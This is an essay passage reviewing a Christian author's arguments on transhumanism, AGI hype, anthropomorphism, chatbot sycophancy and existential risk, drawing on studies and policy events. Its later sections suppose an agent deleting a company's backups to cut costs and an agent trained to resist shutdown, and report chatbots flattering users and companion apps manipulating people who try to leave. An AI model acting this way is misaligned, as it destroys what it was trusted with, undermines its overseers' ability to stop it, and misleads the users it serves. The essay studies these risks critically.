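In *The Death of Death by Tech*, Peckham takes his definitions of transhumanism from transhumanists and their forerunners. The biologist Julian Huxley (Peckham calls him "Julius") proposed the word in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself while remaining human. In 1990, the philosopher Max More went further and wanted science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits.

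Peckham then discusses two forecasts. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari expects humanity to seek "immortality, bliss and divinity" this century, now that it has largely dealt with war, disease and hunger, though he admits that it may not succeed. Ray Kurzweil, as Peckham reports him, expects the Singularity in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with machines. In the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports the same core prediction from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that AI would surpass humanity's collective intelligence and people would escape their biological limits by merging with computers.

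Peckham's main objections are theological. He says transhumanists deny the Fall by treating death as a technical fault rather than a consequence of sin. He calls it idolatry to look to technology for salvation. He also says people trying to become *Homo Deus*, or man-god, overlook Christ, the man-god who already exists. In his view, Christ was God, became human, accepted death and defeated it, so the way to immortality is through dying and rising with him. The theologian Miroslav Volf makes the related point in Christianity Today (2025) that people who want to become gods through knowledge and power have misunderstood God, who took on human limits and came to serve.

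None of this will persuade someone who doesn't believe in the Fall or the resurrection, but Volf's article also contains an argument that might. Volf writes that an algorithm, however intelligent, can't tell us who we ought to be or what we should desire. A non-Christian can agree that having a longer life or a faster brain doesn't tell us how to use it, though a transhumanist can reply that more time to work it out would help.

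Peckham also distinguishes therapy from enhancement. He welcomes antibiotics, cataract surgery and genetically engineered cancer treatments, but says that enhancing the brain or changing the body will lead to a "dumbing-down of humanity". This argument doesn't depend on Christian premises, but the article gives no evidence for it and draws no clear line between therapy and enhancement. Peckham treats ageing bodies as proper objects of therapy, yet he lists investments in slowing or reversing ageing among the transhumanist projects. He also mentions implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which let severely paralysed patients communicate with a computer by thought, but the same kind of device could be an enhancement for someone who isn't paralysed.

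The soul argument works against only some of these hopes. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, distinguishes biological transhumanism, which works on our present bodies, from the post-biological kind. If people have souls, mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, would have to copy them, but a drug that let people live to 150 would not. Dorobantu traces the hope of uploading to the belief that a mind is just a pattern of information, and says the Christian idea of spirit is much richer than that.

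Some objections to uploading don't depend on the soul. If a scan left the original person alive, there would be two of them, and the original would still die, which suggests that the computer holds a copy rather than the person. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (*Christian Bioethics*, 2025) objects on moral grounds that replacing a person's organic parts with inorganic ones would kill the human animal, and that nobody could intend the replacement without intending the killing. Peckham uses neither argument, though both would reach readers whom his own arguments won't.

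### What Christian transhumanists say

Peckham says that Christian transhumanists have been "sucked in" by the ideology and want salvation through "Christ plus technology". That description doesn't fit Caleb Strom's statement of their beliefs, *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, very well. Strom writes that "technology itself is not a source of salvation" because human selfishness can corrupt even well-meant uses of it. He also says that freedom from death is not enough without "spiritual and moral transformation". Like Peckham, he takes the resurrected Jesus as the model for what humanity should become.

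Strom and Peckham do disagree about death. Strom calls the Fall an allegory, while Peckham treats it as the event that brought death into the world. Strom thinks a Christian can believe that God means to overcome death "partly through technology", but Peckham thinks this is for Christ alone to do. Strom calls resurrection "an advanced form of technology", in which God restarts a person's consciousness in a new setting. This is fairly close to Polkinghorne's idea of a pattern that God remembers and embodies again, though it sounds outlandish beside Peckham's account.

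Strom argues that people will make AGI in their own image, so it will bear God's image "in a secondary way". He says nobody knows enough about consciousness to predict whether AGI will be conscious. He is more cautious than Peckham here, although he is sure that an AI smarter than humans is coming.

### AGI, transhumanism and the new "singularity"

Peckham suspects that people who pursue AGI are really transhumanists. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has raised billions to pursue it, and asks why anyone would do so without believing in "enhancing and transforming human capability". There are many other reasons, including profit, scientific curiosity and the hope of curing diseases. Enhancing human capability also falls short of transhumanism as More conceived it, which meant changing what humans are. A tractor enhances what a farmer can do without changing the farmer in that way.

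Peckham has a better case against Altman personally. Kahn reports that Altman and Musk have both said humans will eventually need to merge with computers. They say merging may be the only way to control superintelligent machines. This aim is different from living forever, but merging is still the kind of change to human nature that Peckham opposes.

Several technology executives now say the singularity has already begun. Kahn reports that Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and that Altman agreed in July. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that it had started on 1 January. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun this year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is only in its "foothills".

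Most of this has little to do with Kurzweil's idea of humans merging with machines. Clark quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity in a 1993 essay. Clark used the word for the point at which AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Stripe's evidence is that the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Those figures show that many people are starting businesses, which could partly reflect excitement about AI, but they have no bearing on immortality. OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematical papers, on more than 370 outstanding problems, is closer to what Clark means.

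A Christian who accepts that a singularity in Clark's sense has begun could still agree with everything Peckham says about the Fall, idolatry and Christ, but would find it harder to agree with him that AI has no intelligence.

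## How does Peckham think hype distorts the public's view of AI risk?

Peckham argues that human-like language and design lead people to credit machines with minds, so that they trust chatbots too much and come to depend on them. He also argues that industry leaders' warnings about human extinction drew governments' attention towards "imagined future risks" and away from surveillance, bias and addiction.

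### Seeing a person in the machine

In August 2023 Peckham wrote that the danger of generative AI systems is less that they are intelligent than "that we think that they are". The main example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested one of the company's chatbots. In 2022 Lemoine told senior managers that it might be sentient. He said that if he hadn't known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

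Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, so his case supports Peckham's argument that people feel they are talking to a person even after being told it's a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that warning labels may do little, because users can keep treating a chatbot as human after reading them.

Peckham's other example from that article is a press conference that the UN staged in July 2023 with humanoid robots. Reporters asked whether robots would take over the world or take people's jobs. Peckham says, without citing a source, that the developers had prepared the robots to give the right answers to such predictable questions. He argues that this shows the robots can't think at all. But if the answers were rehearsed, they aren't evidence either way about whether the robots could think.

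By March 2024, in *Is ChatGPT really your friend?*, Peckham was more concerned with what such machines do to their users. According to a table the article reprints from the 2021 book, people might come to prefer a digital assistant to a human being because it is easier to deal with, doesn't answer back and does what they command. The table also includes a warning that users accept the assistant's answers without question. Peckham advises limiting use, choosing face-to-face contact and looking things up with a text search instead of asking an assistant.

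In June 2026 Peckham described a talk at Reading School, after which a boy asked, "Does AI have a personality because it's always happy to see me?" Peckham answers that the personality is an illusion. But the boy had noticed something real, because developers choose how warm a chatbot's replies are. A chatbot that greets every user cheerfully gives a child a fairly sensible reason to ask.

Peckham tends to assume that the more people see a mind in a machine, the more they trust it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested this on 410 American adults. The participants rated how far ChatGPT could have conscious experiences and 20 other mental states. They also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers.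 The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time.

About 57% of the participants thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, although the median rating was only 6 out of 100. Those who rated it as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less likely. People who thought it was more intelligent, meaning that it had more of abilities such as memory, knowledge and reasoning, took its advice much more often.

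So Lemoine's mistake, if it was one, differs from the mistake that leads people to believe a wrong answer. Peckham's warning about people thinking that AI is *intelligent* fits the result better than his example does. But as earlier sections showed, AI now reasons well at some tasks, so relying on it is often sensible. It becomes a problem when people can't tell which answers to trust. The same review describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Accurate advice improved their results and faulty advice worsened them, but consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer.

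### Flattery and companionship

Peckham's 2026 article traces chatbots' flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, to the feedback stage of their training. If developers prefer encouraging replies, the model learns to encourage users whether or not they have earned it.

For evidence, Peckham quotes the abstract of Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models three kinds of material and counted how often the replies that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done:

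- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster.
- On more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed 47%.

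The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. People who got supportive replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, by 28% and 10%. Yet they rated the replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

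These numbers are worrying, but some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery. The study had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the endorsement rates describe products that were already old when Peckham cited the rates as recent.

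In the imagined disputes, half the replies had the tone of a close friend and half sounded like a machine. Peckham doesn't mention that the friendly tone affected how people saw the chatbot but not how they judged the dispute. The harm came from the chatbot agreeing with the user. A machine-like chatbot could presumably do the same harm if it always took the user's side, so making chatbots less human-like, the remedy Peckham's first claim suggests, would leave much of this problem in place.

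Dependence is easier to find among people who use AI for company. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion, and that most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

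Peckham would expect the link with loneliness, but the Gallup researchers warn that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else explains both. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most AI companions can't be replacing friends altogether. Young people with no friendships of any kind stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. That fits fairly well with the end of Peckham's 2026 article, where he asks parents, teachers and church leaders to give children more of their attention.

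Some companion apps clearly try to keep people hooked. The anthropomorphism review cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found that companion chatbots sent manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye. One app, Flourish, did not, so companies can choose to avoid this. The review also cites a study of 582 posts by users of the companion app Replika. Some felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs and occasionally put them before their own. For these users, believing in the machine's feelings was part of the harm. The posts came from people who had chosen to write about their mental health, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

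### Did talk of extinction distract governments?

Peckham also argues that the leaders of AI companies have drawn governments' attention to existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. He put this more strongly each time. In March 2024 he found it ironic that these leaders were warning of such a risk. He said their "agenda setting" had been so successful that Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023, after which Britain and the United States set up safety institutes that he considered too focused on "future risks". In May 2024, in *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, for Christ Over All, he called these "imagined future risks". In January 2025, in his Christ Over All article on transhumanism, he wrote that the leaders had "successfully persuaded governments" to attend to "claimed existential threats", and that only the European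 Union was legislating against present dangers.

Peckham is concerned about specific harms. He thinks a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face is harmless, but a state that uses the same technology for mass surveillance takes away people's freedom, and they can't opt out. He also lists biased data and unfair automated decisions, which harm minorities most.

Many others have made this complaint. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from the House of Lords, which did not rule out catastrophe but thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

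If existential warnings crowd out other worries, people who read them should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

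The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones. In the second experiment, there was a hint that the existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. Their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

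The experiments are good evidence about the public, but Peckham's claim is about governments, which have limited staff and money. A minister could worry about bias as much as ever and still give the new institute's budget to research on bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the distraction claim contested because the experiments count against it for individuals but leave open whether it holds for institutions. Answering that question requires looking at what the institutions did.

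In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would work on serious security threats, including chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for similar security risks and works with companies on voluntary standards.

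Peckham was therefore right that the institutes would not do much for people who suffer from biased decisions. His explanation fits less well, because both governments dropped the word "safety" and talked more about security and economic growth. Officials driven by fear of extinction would probably not have done that. Fraud and child abuse are also harms that already happen. The British institute has even studied one of Peckham's own subjects, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that a third of people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

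### Was only the EU legislating?

Peckham's statement about the EU was wrong when he made it in early 2025. New York City already required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by algorithms in May 2024, though the state later postponed it. China had introduced rules for generative AI services in 2023, and South Korea's parliament had passed a general AI law in December 2024. The EU's AI Act was the most ambitious of these laws. It bans some of the practices Peckham fears most, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks.

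In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, an abuse that Peckham had described in 2023 using the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. That autumn California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots, which must remind children that they are talking to a machine. Legislators there were evidently able to consider both catastrophic risks and the harms of existing products.

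Britain fits Peckham's argument better, since it still has no general AI law. But in June 2026 he gave a different reason for this, writing that the government is slow to regulate because it fears hindering innovation, by which it really means "market adoption". Commercial pressure seems the more likely explanation, and it would have held back rules on bias and addiction even without talk of extinction.

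Peckham's view of regulation is also more mixed than his complaint suggests. In 2023 he criticised Britain's Online Safety Bill, which was meant to protect people from present harms, because he feared that platforms would remove lawful Christian views and that scanning software would let the state look at private messages. He warned that such laws could become "a backdoor for digital totalitarianism". Anyone who wants governments to deal with present harms has to accept some law of this kind, and Peckham doesn't say in these articles what a good one would look like.

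### How a machine without a mind could do serious harm

Peckham never explains at length why he thinks the existential risks are imaginary. The most likely reason is his belief that AI has no intelligence or will of its own. If so, the inference fails, as his own examples show. He worries about software that helps decide who gets a loan or parole, and he cites a passenger who won a case against an airline after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Such systems can hurt someone without being conscious or understanding anything in his sense, as long as something or somebody acts on their output.

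The same holds for larger harms. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its servers and tells it to cut storage costs, and the agent deletes the backups because that saves the most. The company loses its backups even though the agent feels no malice and may not understand, in Peckham's sense, what a backup is for. Now suppose developers train an agent by rewarding it whenever it completes a task. Interruptions prevent it from completing tasks, so the training can also reward ways of getting round whoever or whatever interrupts it. Just as a chess program defends its king without caring about it, an agent trained like this might resist being switched off without fearing death.

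How bad the result could be depends on what the system can do, what its users have connected it to and whether anyone can stop it in time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI need not be human-level or general to become a source of existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) acknowledges that many of the usual scenarios assume at least human-level AI, but examines how existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity. This also weakens the division between present and future risks, because flawed software with too much power and too little supervision is both.

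None of this makes extinction likely. It means that one can't dismiss the risk by pointing out that machines have no souls.

Outside evaluators now judge the risk in these practical terms. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk.

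METR did not think a catastrophe was close, so Peckham could take some comfort from its judgement. But the models' limited ability is a poor safeguard when developers are working hard to increase it. METR's judgement also doesn't depend on whether the models have experiences, so Peckham could accept it without changing his mind about the soul.

### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Peckham thinks the companies developing AI care less about its effect on society than about profit and dominating the market. As part of his evidence, he cites Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, which described the spread of chatbots in 2025 as "habit formation at an unprecedented scale" and meant it as good news. The sycophancy experiments also support this view, because a company whose chatbot flatters people can expect more of them to come back.

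METR's review is another reason for suspicion. METR said that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case, though, the company had been too reassuring about catastrophic risk, whereas Peckham accuses the industry of exaggerating it.

The latest proposals to raise questions about motives are in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let governments block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to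 suit itself.

Sacks's charge has some merit. Large companies can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so shared rules could protect all three companies from newcomers. Amodei also opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic more. But a power to block training would first affect the companies doing the most advanced training, including Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for much less.

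Peckham and Sacks distrust the same people for nearly opposite reasons. Peckham thinks the warnings help companies avoid regulation of the products they already sell, while Sacks thinks they help companies get regulation that hurts competitors. Both could be partly right and the risk could still be real, just as fires are real even though smoke-alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of them. Peckham's own 2023 article mentions senior people who had resigned from industry jobs to speak out about the pace of AI development, and it's hard to see how they stood to gain commercially.

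### Does Peckham exaggerate in the other direction?

Nicoleta Acatrinei, an economist and theologian who shares Peckham's faith, admires *Masters or Slaves?* but thinks its own picture of AI is lopsided. In her review for AI and Faith, she notes that Peckham acknowledges AI's benefits a couple of times but writes overwhelmingly about its risks, which makes him sound like a prophet of doom. She suggests that *Slaves or Masters* would have been a more accurate title. She argues that people can reduce a technology's harm by developing its good uses as well as by restraining its bad ones, so a book mostly about restraint leaves out half of what they could do. She asks Peckham to write a second book about the benefits.

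In his 2024 articles, Peckham lists several good uses of AI, including surgical robots, mine clearance, fraud detection and aids for disabled people. He thinks AI should extend what people can do without replacing them. In 2026 he said that he isn't asking anyone to give up technology.

Peckham is less fair about AI's scientific benefits. In March 2024, he used protein structure prediction as an example of the gap between hype and reality, writing that AI had "quite some way to go" before it could predict structures that laboratories hadn't already determined. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had done this in 2020, in a competition whose organisers withheld the laboratory results until the predictions were in, and by 2022 it had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Peckham was right that proteins change shape according to their surroundings, which such predictions capture less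 well. But a reader who relied on his article would have thought one of AI's clearest successes was mostly marketing.
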